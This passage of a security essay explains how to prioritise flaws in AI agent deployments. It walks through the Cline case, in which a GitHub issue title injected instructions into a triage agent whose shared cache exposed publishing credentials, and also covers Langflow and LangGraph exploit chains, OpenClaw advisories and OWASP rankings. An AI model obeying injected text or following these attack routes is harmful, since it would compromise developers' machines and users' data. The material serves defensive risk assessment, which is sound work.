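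*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) argues for combining detectors that work in different ways, since an attacker must then evade all of them at once. This argument is more convincing when the detectors also examine different things. A filter checks the words in an incoming email, while the recipient restriction checks the outgoing address, so text that gets past the filter doesn't change the address list. If the filter stopped 95% of attacks on both routes and the restriction stopped 90% of the rest, the chance of a successful attack on each route would fall to 0.0015 and the expected loss to about $6,000, assuming one attempt on each route.

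The reductions from layered controls multiply only where the controls cover the same route. Suppose the company buys two independent filters that each stop 95% of attacks. Putting both on email text leaves attachments open and gives an expected loss of about $601,000, compared with about $60,000 if it puts one on each route. Schneier compared defending only one route to planting an enormous stake in the ground and hoping the enemy runs into it, when a lower fence all the way round would do more.

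## When should a minor flaw be fixed first?

On the invented company's figures, finding A is nowhere near finding B. No repair of the leaked system prompt can save more than $3,000 a year, while restricting who can receive the agent's email saves about $900,000. But engineers who want to start with a minor flaw are sometimes right. They have a good case if at least one of these conditions holds:

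- the flaw is a step in a route to a much larger harm
- attackers are exploiting it now
- the repair is very cheap
- a law or contract requires the repair

Each of these can also serve as an excuse for doing the easier job, so a team needs a way to tell the difference.

### A step towards a larger harm

Nearly any flaw might help an attacker somehow, and AIVSS raises low scores on roughly that assumption. A team should require a more specific argument before fixing a minor flaw first. Whoever proposes it should name the larger harm, list the steps from the flaw to that harm, and show that the repair would make the harm less likely. If an attacker could easily cause the same harm without the flaw, the argument doesn't justify fixing it first.

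The AI coding tool Cline had a flaw that passes this test. In December 2025, its developers added an agent to sort incoming issues on its public GitHub repository. According to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent that read it had permission to run commands on the machine hosting the job. The issue's title went straight into the agent's prompt, so a stranger could put instructions in a title and the agent might carry them out.

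The triage agent could do little harm directly. It could read the project's code and write to issues, and the only secret it held was a key for Anthropic's models. But it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the project's other automated jobs. One of those jobs, which published a test version of Cline every night, ran files from the cache and held the publishing credentials. An attacker who controlled the agent could therefore plant files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to run them and collect the credentials.

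In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) found that these credentials could also publish the production version, because the marketplaces tied each one to a publisher or package, not to a type of release. Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach Cline, but received only a ticket number. When he published his findings on 9 February, Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

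While replacing its credentials, Cline deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry from which developers install its command-line tool, and left the exposed one working. The next day someone wrote to Khan anonymously and claimed to have valid credentials. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced them all. On 17 February someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of the tool.

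That release contained the same program as the previous one and added only an instruction to install OpenClaw, a separate open-source agent, on the user's computer. It stayed up for about eight hours, and LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of 4,000 downloads. Rizwan rates the harm to users as low. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs agreed, telling The Hacker News (2026) that OpenClaw is not malicious and that the installation did not start its background service. The attacker could have shipped malware instead. Khan worried more about Cline's editor extension, which had five million installs. The same route exposed its credentials.

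Nobody has proved that the attacker came in through the triage agent. Khan found signs that somebody tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and he considers the agent the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a newsletter article, claims that the attacker found Khan's test before he published it and used it against Cline. The weakness was real in any case, because the agent ran Khan's commands every time he tried it on a copy of the project.

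### Would a threat model have rated the triage agent as minor?

If the team had started by diagramming the agent's work, it would probably have missed the cache that linked the agent's job to another job. The diagram would show an issue coming in, a request to the model and a reply going out, so the worst results in view would be some silly replies and a stolen model key. It would leave out the cache because sorting issues doesn't require one, even though GitHub gives every job in a project access to it. A blast-radius map that started from credentials could also miss the link, because the two jobs shared files rather than a login.

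The agent's ability to run commands should have been a warning. Rizwan now compares granting it to giving every GitHub user the same ability. The agent read untrustworthy input and could change state, so its rating under Meta's Rule of Two would depend on whether the machine it ran on counted as a sensitive system. A team that thought of the agent as a tool for sorting bug reports could easily have decided that the machine didn't count.

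The team would have had a better chance of finding this route if it had started from the publishing credentials and worked backwards, as in an attack tree. It would have asked what the nightly job runs, found the cache, and then asked who can write to it. Any stranger can start a job that can. Removing the agent's ability to run commands would have blocked the route, as would keeping the cache out of the publishing job. Flaws in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, are also more serious when chained together than they are separately.

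### Are attackers exploiting it now?

Evidence that attackers are exploiting a flaw replaces the team's guess about how likely an attack is, and how much it should change the order of fixes depends on how low that guess was. If a team had put the chance of an attack at one in a thousand a year, and criminals then began attacking similar companies that way, the expected loss might rise several hundredfold. Finding A's chance is already 0.6, so even certainty would raise its expected loss only from $3,000 to $5,000. The team should first check that attackers are using the flaw against systems like its own, which a researcher's demonstration doesn't establish. It should then check whether the corrected expected loss is greater than that of the alternative.

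Most published flaws have a number in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). A team can use that number to look up the flaw's score in the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that attackers will exploit it within the next 30 days. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) explain in *Prompting the Priorities* that EPSS uses a machine-learning model with over 1,000 data points, including social media activity and the development of attack tools. They estimate that attackers ever exploit only 2 to 7% of flaws, so a good forecast can save a team a lot of unnecessary work.

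An EPSS score covers 30 days, so a team needs to convert it before comparing it with an annual estimate. A steady 5% every 30 days comes to about 46% over a year, if the periods are independent. The annual figure is still the chance that attackers will exploit the flaw somewhere, not at a particular company, and it doesn't account for the damage.

The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a list of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), which records flaws that attackers have already used, whereas EPSS forecasts exploitation. Being listed is a strong reason to fix a flaw that looks minor. Absence from the list is much weaker evidence of safety, because such labels depend on the period observed and the curators' policy, as Ullah, Khan and colleagues (2026) note in *LLMs for Software Vulnerability Prediction and Prioritization*.

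A newly published flaw is not necessarily under attack. OWASP argues that AI is shortening the time from disclosure to attack, but in *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026) examined a decade of public records and found no noticeable change so far.

### Findings A and B on CISA's decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which CISA developed with Carnegie Mellon University, replaces the score with a decision tree. An analyst answers four questions, and the answers lead to one of four outcomes:

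- **Track:** repair the flaw on the normal update schedule.
- **Track\*:** keep the normal schedule but monitor the flaw more closely.
- **Attend:** involve supervisors and repair it sooner than normal.
- **Act:** involve the leadership and repair it as soon as possible.

The table applies CISA's version to the invented company.

| Question | Possible answers | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|---|
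| Exploitation: what evidence is there of attacks? | None, public proof of concept, active | Public proof of concept | Public proof of concept |
| Automatable: can attackers reliably automate the steps up to and including exploitation? | No, yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical impact: how much control or information does the attacker gain? | Partial, total | Partial | Total |
| Mission and well-being: how badly would it harm the organisation or people's health and safety? | Low, medium, high | Low | Medium |
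| **Outcome** | | **Track** | **Track\*** |

Both findings count as having a public proof of concept because the category includes any well-known method of attack. The answers on automation are debatable, but changing them would not change either outcome. Finding B's rating is medium because a $2,000,000 loss would hurt the company without stopping its work or endangering anyone's health. If the company judged the harm to its business irreversible, the rating would be high and the outcome would change to Attend.

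The order is right, but the tree puts both findings on the normal schedule, even though finding B has a 51% chance of costing $2,000,000 within a year. Only evidence of active attacks would raise finding B to Act. If attackers were exploiting finding A but not finding B, finding A would move to Attend and overtake finding B, which would be a mistake by the company's figures.

SSVC makes more sense for an organisation with thousands of published flaws, most of which nobody will ever attack. Its normal schedule is also designed for updates that arrive regularly, but no supplier will send the company an update that restricts the permissions of the company's agent.

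### Weaknesses without a catalogue number

EPSS and the KEV list cover only vulnerabilities with CVE numbers, and neither of the company's findings has one. The weaknesses come from how the company set up one agent, so they would not appear in either source even if criminals were using the same trick against dozens of other support agents. The company can still answer SSVC's questions by hand, but it has to find its own evidence of exploitation.

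The catalogue came too late to help Cline. OSV's advisory on the altered release, *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), appeared on 19 February. By then Cline had withdrawn the release, and the triage agent had been gone for ten days. The useful evidence was in Cline's own records, which showed that the nightly job had failed in an unusual way more than two weeks before the release.

A company with such a weakness should therefore review its logs and any incidents involving similar agents. Underhill reported that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection. This is relevant to finding B, but it is evidence of preparation rather than of attacks on support agents.

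### Can a language model do the triage?

Answering four questions about every flaw takes time, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In October 2025 Al Haddad and colleagues tested four inexpensive models on 384 published flaws and compared their answers with CISA's. CISA doesn't publish an answer on mission and well-being, which depends on the organisation, so the researchers invented three organisations: a national power company, a supermarket chain and a small-town leisure centre. They tried twelve prompting techniques and sent about 166,000 queries.

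Answers to each question were graded with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model raises false alarms or misses real cases. The best combination of model and prompt scored 0.79 on exploitation, 0.66 on automation and 0.65 on technical impact, but only 0.43 on mission and well-being.

The researchers then ran the answers through the decision tree. Gemini Flash 1.5 reached the correct outcome in 54% of cases, and the other three models in 19 to 28%. Answering "Track" every time would have been correct in 79% of cases, though it would have missed every urgent flaw. All four models overrated flaws more often than they underrated them. Claude 3 Haiku's answers led to "Act" in 62% of cases, when the correct share was 2%. A team that followed its advice would again have far more urgent work than it could do.

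All four models are now old, and three were their developers' cheaper versions, so the results are a poor guide to current models. Newer studies only partly address this problem. *A Temporal Paradox in Software Vulnerability Prioritization* (Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) tested three of the same models on flaws published before and after their training data ended. The best score on exploitation was 0.77 for the earlier flaws and 0.82 for the later ones, so memorised answers probably don't explain the good results. The overall difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level. Only 20 of the 384 flaws were on the KEV list, so there were few urgent cases to learn from.

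*From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) tested several models, including the newer ChatGPT-5, on CVSS ratings rather than SSVC. ChatGPT-5 was the most precise of them across more than 31,000 flaws. As a group, the models beat a simple baseline by a wide margin on some metrics, such as loss of availability, and by less on others, such as attack complexity.

Ullah and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and concluded that these systems should support analysts, not replace them. None of the studies measured whether a model's explanations improve an analyst's decisions. A better model might well collect evidence of exploitation faster than a person, but it couldn't estimate the harm to the support company without information on the value of the records and what the agent could reach.

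### Repairs that take minutes

A minor flaw should be fixed first if its repair removes more expected loss per day of work, including testing, than the alternatives. Restricting the agent's recipients removes $901,800 of expected loss a year for ten days' work, or about $90,000 per day. The better filter removes at most $3,000 for five days' work, or $600 per day, and would have to take only about 16 minutes to match the restriction.

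Starting with the filter would also leave the customer records exposed for another week, at an expected cost of about $17,300. That is nearly six times the most the filter could save in a year.

Some repairs are quick. Cline removed its triage agent in half an hour and could have done so on the day Khan first wrote. Waiting made the work much harder, because Cline then had to replace every credential that an attacker might have taken.

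A small repair can also go first if it delays nothing. Suppose another department has to approve the recipient restriction and will take a week to reply. The engineers can spend that week on the filter without delaying the fix for finding B, as long as they have no other work to do on B, such as preparing the tests.

### Laws and contracts

A legal or contractual requirement is a good reason to fix a minor flaw first if someone can point to the clause and show that it covers the flaw. A general appeal to "compliance" is not enough. Khan noted that Cline advertised its compliance with SOC 2, a standard under which an outside auditor examines a company's controls, while his messages to its security address went unanswered. Such an audit may be a reason to handle reports properly, but not to fix one flaw before another.

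The team also has to check what the clause requires and by when. A temporary safeguard, or a written decision to tolerate the risk, might be enough. A repair with a deadline doesn't have to come first if there is time to do it later. If a customer's contract gave the company 30 days to fix every finding from a security test, the company could repair B and then A in 15 working days, or three weeks, and still comply. If only a week remained, the company would have to choose between them, and should fix A first only if the penalty for missing the deadline exceeded the $17,300 expected cost of leaving B for another week.

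### What would move finding A up?

On the evidence so far, finding A meets none of the four conditions. The filter takes five days, no contract requires it, and active exploitation would add at most $2,000 to the expected loss. Nobody has shown that the system prompt helps an attacker steal customer records, though it might. If it describes the agent's tools, for example, an attacker could use those details to word a more convincing instruction.

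OWASP says attackers can work out many of the prompt's rules by using the application, which suggests that having the prompt would give them only a small advantage. The company could measure that advantage by having testers attack a copy of the agent, some with the prompt and some without.

Even a small advantage would be worth more than the direct loss from finding A. If keeping the prompt secret lowered the chance of theft on each route from 0.30 to 0.28, it would save about $57,000 a year. That would justify adding the filter, but not before the recipient restriction. To be the first fix, the filter would have to roughly halve the chance of theft on each route, to about 0.15.

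A password in the prompt would change the order of fixes. Suppose an engineer had pasted the database login into the prompt, and the database accepted connections from outside the company. Anyone who got the agent to reveal its prompt could then read every customer record directly, even if the company had restricted the agent's email. The company should replace that login and remove it from the prompt before fixing anything else on the list.

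## How does a flaw in a shared framework compare with a flaw in one deployment?

Findings A and B both come from how the invented company set up its own agent. Suppose the company then learns of a flaw in the framework the agent is built on. The maintainers, who write and release the framework's code, treat the flaw as their most urgent problem, but the company might reasonably deal with finding B first, because it and the maintainers are counting different losses.

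### One flaw on two lists

Suppose 5,000 deployments use the framework, and the flaw has an expected loss of $20,000 a year in each. The total is $100 million a year, so maintainers who count the harm to all their users are right to rank the flaw above finding B, which has an expected loss of $1,020,000. The company counts only its own losses, and finding B's is about fifty times the flaw's $20,000, so it is right to rank finding B first.

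The amount of work each repair takes can still reverse the company's order. Restricting who can receive the agent's email, which fixes finding B, removes about $90,000 of expected loss per day of work. If the maintainers have released a fixed version of the framework and the company can install and test it in an hour, the upgrade removes $20,000 in an eighth of a working day. That is a rate of $160,000 per day, so the upgrade should go first. The two repairs rank equally if the upgrade takes about an hour and three-quarters. If the upgrade breaks the agent's code and takes a week to fix, finding B should go first.

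The $20,000 is also an average, and may not be the expected loss for any actual deployment. Perhaps only 500 of the 5,000 deployments use the faulty feature, and each of those has an expected loss of $200,000. The maintainers' total is the same, but the company's own expected loss is either $200,000 or nothing, so it needs to find out whether its deployment uses the feature.

The maintainers' figure has a different weakness. A new release protects only the deployments that install it, so if 40% never upgrade, $40 million of the expected loss remains. Most of that loss also falls on users, which gives maintainers less reason to spend money preventing it.

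### Losses that arrive together

Suppose the $20,000 represents a 1% chance each year of losing $2,000,000. If thefts are independent, about 50 of the 5,000 deployments lose the money in a typical year, and the number rarely falls outside 30 to 70. But if one attacker can exploit the flaw everywhere at once, no thefts occur in most years, and about once a century all 5,000 deployments lose $2,000,000 each. Over a hundred years, both patterns produce about 5,000 thefts and $10 billion in losses.

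Simultaneous thefts are worse than independent ones because insurers and investigators can handle only so many at once. An insurer with $150 million set aside could pay for 75 thefts, enough to cover the independent losses in almost every year. After a simultaneous attack, it could compensate only 75 of 5,000 victims. Firms that investigate break-ins would also run out of staff, and a company that waited weeks for help might lose more than $2 million. Its customers might be unable to switch to a competitor, because competitors would be dealing with the same attack.

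These knock-on effects are the only reason for a single deployer to care whether others suffer too. If a simultaneous attack would cost the support company $3,000,000 instead of $2,000,000, its expected loss from the framework flaw rises to $30,000, which is still far below its expected loss from finding B. An insurer or a regulator has much more reason to worry about many deployers being attacked at once.

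A shared flaw has one advantage for defenders, since one warning can reach every deployer and one fix can work for all of them. This helps only if deployers install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw.

### How quickly attackers reached Langflow servers

Langflow is an open-source framework for building agents by connecting blocks on a screen. On 17 March 2026 its maintainers published an advisory about a flaw that let anyone run code on a Langflow server with a single web request. The security firm Sysdig set up vulnerable servers as bait and recorded the first attack about 20 hours after the advisory (*CVE-2026-33017*, 2026). Nobody had published a working exploit, so the attackers had apparently built one from the advisory.

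Four IP addresses sent the same test within 35 minutes, probably on behalf of one operator. Later attackers searched for configuration files, tried to install more software, and copied the servers' environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. Sysdig puts the median time for organisations to install a patch at about 20 days. At that pace, half would still have been vulnerable almost three weeks after the attacks began, so separate companies could have suffered losses at the same time.

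Bait servers record what attackers attempt but don't measure how many companies they steal from, and Sysdig saw only six attacking addresses in the first 48 hours. Sysdig also sells the kind of attack detection it recommends. It cites a tracking project that reports a fall in the median time from disclosure to exploitation, from 771 days in 2018 to hours in 2024. This is hard to reconcile with the decade of records in which Lbath and colleagues found no noticeable change. The time to exploitation also varies widely among Langflow's flaws. Researchers disclosed another one in January 2026, and Security Affairs' *Hackers Target Langflow in CVE-2026-0768 Attacks* reports that the security firm VulnCheck first saw attackers use it months later.

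Attacks on Langflow continued through the year. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) reports that 275 IP addresses sent requests exploiting another flaw between 19 and 31 August. The flaw exposes the key that signs Langflow's login tokens, so deployers have to replace the key as well as upgrade, in case someone has already copied it. VulnCheck, which also runs real vulnerable servers as bait, watched one attacker who seemed to want only the credentials on the machine. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) was still reporting exploitation attempts in mid-October.

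Some of the harm falls on people who have never used Langflow. Cashdollar (2026), in *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets*, describes attackers who used a 2025 flaw to install software that floods other computers with traffic. Neither ranking includes this harm, because the maintainers count only harm to their users and the deployer counts only harm to itself.

### Three flaws in LangGraph

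The company can learn more about its own exposure from the conditions an attack needs. LangGraph, whose agents keep information between steps, has over 50 million downloads a month. It saves the agent's progress through a component called a checkpointer, which writes to a database. Porat (2026), in *From SQLi to RCE*, describes three flaws in this part of LangGraph that Check Point Research reported to the developers in November 2025:

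- **SQL injection with SQLite.** An application can search old checkpoints with a filter. LangGraph pasted the names of the filter's fields straight into the database query, so an attacker who chose those names could add commands to the query.
- **Unsafe deserialisation.** When LangGraph turned a saved checkpoint back into program objects, it would load any Python function named in the data and call it. An attacker could name the function that runs operating-system commands.
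- **Injection with Redis.** The checkpointer for Redis, another database, had the same kind of flaw in its filter.

The deserialisation flaw looks limited by itself, because the attacker first needs a way to alter the saved data. The Hacker News (2026) gives it a CVSS score of 6.8 (Medium). The SQLite injection removes the need to alter that data. The attacker adds to the query so that the database returns an invented checkpoint alongside the real ones. LangGraph then deserialises the invented checkpoint, and the attacker's command runs on the server.

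FIRST's CVSS guidance lets an analyst score such a chain as a whole by combining the easiest way in with the worst impact. FIRST also asks the analyst to list each flaw and its score. A deployer who saw only the 6.8 would underestimate the danger of having both flaws.

According to Porat, teams were at risk if they hosted LangGraph themselves, used the SQLite or Redis checkpointer, and let users control the filter in a function that retrieves the agent's history. LangChain, the company that develops LangGraph, also sells a managed service, which was not vulnerable because it uses PostgreSQL instead and so never ran the faulty filter code. Porat also found less serious injection flaws in the PostgreSQL checkpointer, which LangChain fixed.

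LangChain released a fix for the SQLite injection three weeks after the report, and that fix alone was enough to break the attack chain. It fixed the Redis flaw in February 2026 and the deserialisation flaw in March. This order was sensible for a maintainer because the first fix protected users from the worst result while the others took longer.

### Can an attacker reach the flaw?

Each condition in the LangGraph case gives a deployer something to check before accepting a published severity:

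1. Does the deployment run an affected version, perhaps inside another package?
2. Does it use the affected feature, with the affected settings?
3. Can an outsider influence the input that triggers the flaw?
4. What could an attacker read or change from the affected program?

The third question is harder to answer for an agent than for ordinary software. Suppose the support agent uses LangGraph with SQLite, and only employees can search its history directly, so no customer can type a filter. A stranger's email could still cause the model to write the malicious filter if the model can search the history with a tool and choose the filter's field names. The team therefore has to treat anything the model writes as input that an outsider can influence.

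If the answer to any of the first three questions is no, the company can upgrade on its normal schedule. It should still record the reason, because a developer might later add a history page that makes the flaw reachable.

Under CVSS, deployers are meant to make this kind of correction. Somebody who scores a flaw in a library, a package of code that other programs use, can't know what all those programs do with it. FIRST therefore asks analysts to score the "reasonable worst-case scenario". In its example of a library that converts images, the analyst assumes that programs accept images from strangers over a network and pass them to the library unchecked. If some of those programs might run with high privileges, the analyst assumes that too. The analyst should publish these assumptions with the score.

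A program that uses the library needs its own score. If the program opens only local files, the attack no longer counts as coming over the network. If it never calls the faulty function, its score for that flaw is 0, even if the public catalogue rates the flaw Critical. The published score is more useful to the library's maintainers, who have to consider every plausible user.

A managed service isn't always the safer option. Another Langflow flaw let a logged-in user run somebody else's workflow by supplying its identifier. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) quotes Sysdig's finding that on a single self-hosted server, this allows nothing that the March flaw doesn't. A service with many customers may isolate each one's programs, so an attacker who runs code in one customer's area can't reach the others. The identifier flaw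 gets around this isolation because the service itself runs the victim's workflow with the victim's credentials. The operator of a shared service should therefore treat it as urgent. Someone with a single server and both flaws unpatched would gain very little by fixing only this one.

### What do 470 advisories measure?

A company choosing a framework, or deciding whether to leave one, might judge it by the number of published advisories. That number is alarming for OpenClaw, the agent that the altered Cline release installed. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 advisories that researchers filed between 31 January and 15 April 2026.

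The largest group, 121 advisories, concerned the gateway, which passes messages between OpenClaw's other parts. Seven of these were rated Critical and 47 High, together nearly half the group. Another 119 advisories concerned the connections to messaging services such as Telegram and Slack, and 77 concerned the rules on which commands the agent may run. Only 11 concerned the text that the model reads. Advisories normally describe problems that developers can correct in code, so this low count doesn't show that prompt injection is rare or harmless.

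Many of the errors are familiar from ordinary software. Thirteen advisories describe the same mistake, in which OpenClaw decided whose messages to obey by checking a name that the sender could change. On one chat service, if the agent's owner had approved Alice, anyone could rename themselves "alice" and give the agent orders. *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) reports a similar mix of problems in 162 Reddit posts and 180 GitHub issues, mainly access control failures, exposed data, injection and unsafe execution.

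Severity ratings for individual advisories can also understate the risk of flaws used together. Suwansathit and colleagues found three advisories, each rated Moderate or High, describing flaws that together let an attacker run code on the host without logging in.

The number of advisories also depends on how hard people looked. A coordinated audit produced 73 in the first 17 days (about four a day), the next 12 days brought 150 (more than twelve a day), and the following 46 days brought 247 (about five a day). The danger from OpenClaw is unlikely to have tripled in two weeks and then fallen back. OpenClaw had become extremely popular within weeks, and Suwansathit and colleagues describe it as an unusually visible target for researchers. A framework with five advisories may be safer, or nobody may have examined it.

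Totals also depend on the counting rules. The thirteen advisories about changeable names could have been a single advisory. *ASTELD* (2026) notes that trackers reported very different totals for OpenClaw because they grouped records differently. Akhond and colleagues judged that only 180 of 358 GitHub issues with a security label described a concrete concern, and they did not check whether an attacker could exploit those 180.

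The number of exploitable deployments would be more useful to the maintainers. *ASTELD* cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable by anyone over the internet. More than 15,000 of them, or around 3%, were directly exploitable through known flaws that let an attacker run code. A deployer in the other 97% would rank those flaws very differently.

### Design choices that receive no patch

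Upgrading a framework doesn't fix a weakness that its maintainers leave each user to address. OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a sandbox, but Suwansathit and colleagues found that the framework never enforced the isolation itself. The strength of the isolation depended on how each owner had configured the container software, so even a company that installed every release immediately could have a sandbox that confined nothing.

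Developers can also come to see a feature as a flaw. OpenClaw's developers once had an automated test to confirm that the agent accepted messages from approved Telegram usernames. But a user can give up a username and somebody else can claim it, so the developers reversed the test, which now confirms that the agent blocks such messages. They also wrote a tool to convert old lists of usernames into permanent ID numbers, so that the fix wouldn't lock out legitimate users.

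Langflow's March flaw involved a similar choice. The vulnerable server address required no login because it was meant to let the public run shared workflows. Aviral Srivastava, who found the flaw, explained in The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026) that requiring a login would have broken that feature. He recommended letting visitors run only the workflow stored on the server, not code they supplied.

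### Who should fix the Model Context Protocol?

Sometimes the maintainers don't accept that there is anything to fix. In the Model Context Protocol's stdio mode, an application runs a command to start a tool as a separate program on the same machine, then exchanges messages with it. The security firm Cantina explains that this is dangerous when a product lets a model, a user or an editable file influence the command, because whoever controls the command can run anything.

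OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes running commands on six live platforms this way and lists ten vulnerabilities in products built on the protocol. OX estimates that up to 200,000 installations are vulnerable, though it sells a product that detects the problem. It asked Anthropic, which created the protocol, to restrict the commands in its software development kits, the ready-made code that most developers build on. By OX's account, Anthropic declined, called the behaviour "expected" and said that developers were responsible for checking the input.

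The Model Context Protocol project's security policy explains that position. A tool started by an application can already run code on the machine, and the application already has full control over the tool. The project therefore doesn't regard stdio as a sandbox, and makes anyone who needs isolation responsible for providing it. Other companies took a similar view. According to flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, the makers of the coding tool Cursor said the behaviour was by design, since the user has to accept a change to the settings.

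The maintainers are right that stdio is meant to start programs, and that a stranger can choose the command only because of a mistake in some other product. But developers of many separate products made this mistake, which suggests that more will make it while the kits allow any command by default. OX proposes adding a list of approved commands to the kits, which it says would protect every product instantly. This is too optimistic, because each product would have to adopt the new kit, and in one of OX's own examples the attacker got around an approved list by adding arguments to a permitted command.

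Whether the maintainers or the individual teams could reduce the risk with less work depends largely on how many legitimate uses the list would break. OX counts over 200 affected open-source projects. Suppose 200 teams each needed three days to add their own check, for a total of 600 days. If the maintainers needed 40 days to build the list into the kits, and it broke 20 products that took five days each to repair, the total would be 140 days. If it broke 150 products, the total would be 790 days, and separate checks would take less work.

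The maintainers could avoid most of that breakage by turning the list on by default and letting developers turn it off. On these invented figures, they could then reduce the risk with less effort than anyone else, even though the mistakes are in other people's products. Anthropic instead changed its documentation to advise caution with stdio, according to flyingpenguin.

A deployer can't wait for the two sides to agree. OX advises keeping outside input out of the commands that start tools and running the tools in a sandbox. If neither an email nor the model can change the commands the support agent uses to start its tools, the company can rank this flaw well below finding B, however many other installations are vulnerable.

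## Do expert rankings match the recorded incidents?

Checking whether each flaw is reachable and how much damage it could do takes time, so many teams start from a published list of the worst risks. OWASP publishes two lists that could guide the invented company, both based mainly on expert judgement. In August 2026 OWASP checked one of them against several thousand recorded incidents, which gives some idea of how closely expert judgement matches the incidents.

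### The list for agents

The Top 10 for Agentic Applications came out in December 2025. OWASP (2025) describes it as the work of more than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners, with peer review, and mentions no count of incidents. The entries are:

1. agent goal hijack
2. tool misuse and exploitation
3. identity and privilege abuse
4. agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
5. unexpected code execution
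6. memory and context poisoning
7. insecure communication between agents
8. cascading failures, where one error spreads through connected systems
9. human–agent trust exploitation
10. rogue agents

OWASP explains in its AIVSS document that this list largely derives from the ten core risks that AIVSS scores, though the two don't match one to one. For example, AIVSS has no category for rogue agents because it treats them as the result of failures in access control, traceability and goal enforcement.

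Finding B fits at least the first three of the ten entries, because a stranger's email changes the agent's goal and the agent then misuses its mail tool with privileges that the stranger lacks. Finding A, the leaked system prompt, doesn't fit any of them well.

### A vote checked against 6,639 incidents

OWASP's other list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications, covers software that uses a language model as a component. Practitioners' votes alone decided the earlier editions. For the 2026 edition, the project also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. Steve Wilson, the project's founder, told the security vendor ReversingLabs that 6,639 of the records had enough detail for automatic classifiers to sort. The other 1,075 (14%) did not count towards the ranking.

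The expert vote carried 75% of the weight and the recorded incidents 25%. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), the project leaders chose this split because they thought one noisy year of data should not overturn practitioners' judgement. The incidents could still move an entry when they differed sharply from the vote. SC Media gives the resulting order.

| 2026 place | Entry | What it covers | 2025 place |
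|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input that changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Private data that reaches the wrong person | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | More tools, permissions or autonomy than the task needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Faulty or tampered models, data and software from outside | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Corrupted training or reference data | 4 |
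| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Runaway use of computing power or money | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong output that people or programs act on | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Leaks of system prompts, tool descriptions and similar material | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws in the index an application searches for relevant text | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Model output that other software uses unchecked | 5 |

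Finding A belongs to the eighth category, and finding B involves the first three. That agrees with the company's order, but partly by chance, because a category's rank doesn't determine how serious a finding is. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) notes that the severity of hidden context exposure ranges from informational to critical. A leaked prompt containing a database password, which belongs to the eighth category, could be more serious than a first-category injection into an agent with access only to a shop's opening hours.

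The project leaders say that a model's risks belong on the agentic list once it has tools, memory and downstream consequences. The support agent has tools and can do harm downstream, so the company should mainly use the agentic list, which OWASP has not weighed against incident data.

### Where the vote and the record disagreed

Practitioners voted prompt injection first, but it would not have made the top ten on raw incident counts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). Voters placed misinformation near the bottom, but it came near the top of the incident record, and it rose from ninth to seventh. The vote and the incident record matched closely on sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency.

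The final ranking depends on how the vote and the record are weighted. Suppose OWASP had averaged each entry's places in the two, with a weight of 0.75 for the vote and 0.25 for the record. Prompt injection, which was first in the vote and at best eleventh in the record, would have scored at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive information disclosure would have scored 2 if it was second in both, and excessive agency would have scored 3 if it was third in both. Prompt injection would then have finished behind both of them.

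The incident data did not put prompt injection first in OWASP's ranking. It could still come first if OWASP combined points instead of places and voters gave it a large enough lead, or if the project leaders discounted its low incident count. ReversingLabs reports that the 75/25 balance determines every final place, while Invicti attributes prompt injection's first place mainly to the leaders' explanation for the low count.

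Misinformation's ranking fits the formula better. If it ranked ninth in the vote and second in the record, its average would be 7.25, close to its actual place. With equal weights, its average would be 5.5 and prompt injection's would be 6, so the order of the two depends on a weighting that OWASP chose by judgement.

Counting incidents also treats every incident as equally harmful. Invicti gives a hypothetical case in which an engineer wastes three hours looking for a security flaw that an assistant reported but that doesn't exist. That would count as one incident, the same as the theft of every customer record. If the support agent gave 100 wrong answers a year that cost $50 each, the company would have 100 incidents and lose $5,000, while a single theft through finding B would cost it $2,000,000. Misinformation's high place in the record therefore shows that it is common, but the company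 would still need to know what its own agent's mistakes cost.

### Why are there so few recorded prompt injections?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect". It says teams work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer clean attacks reach a public database and the count understates the risk. Advait Patel, who created an OWASP security tool, gave ReversingLabs a similar explanation.

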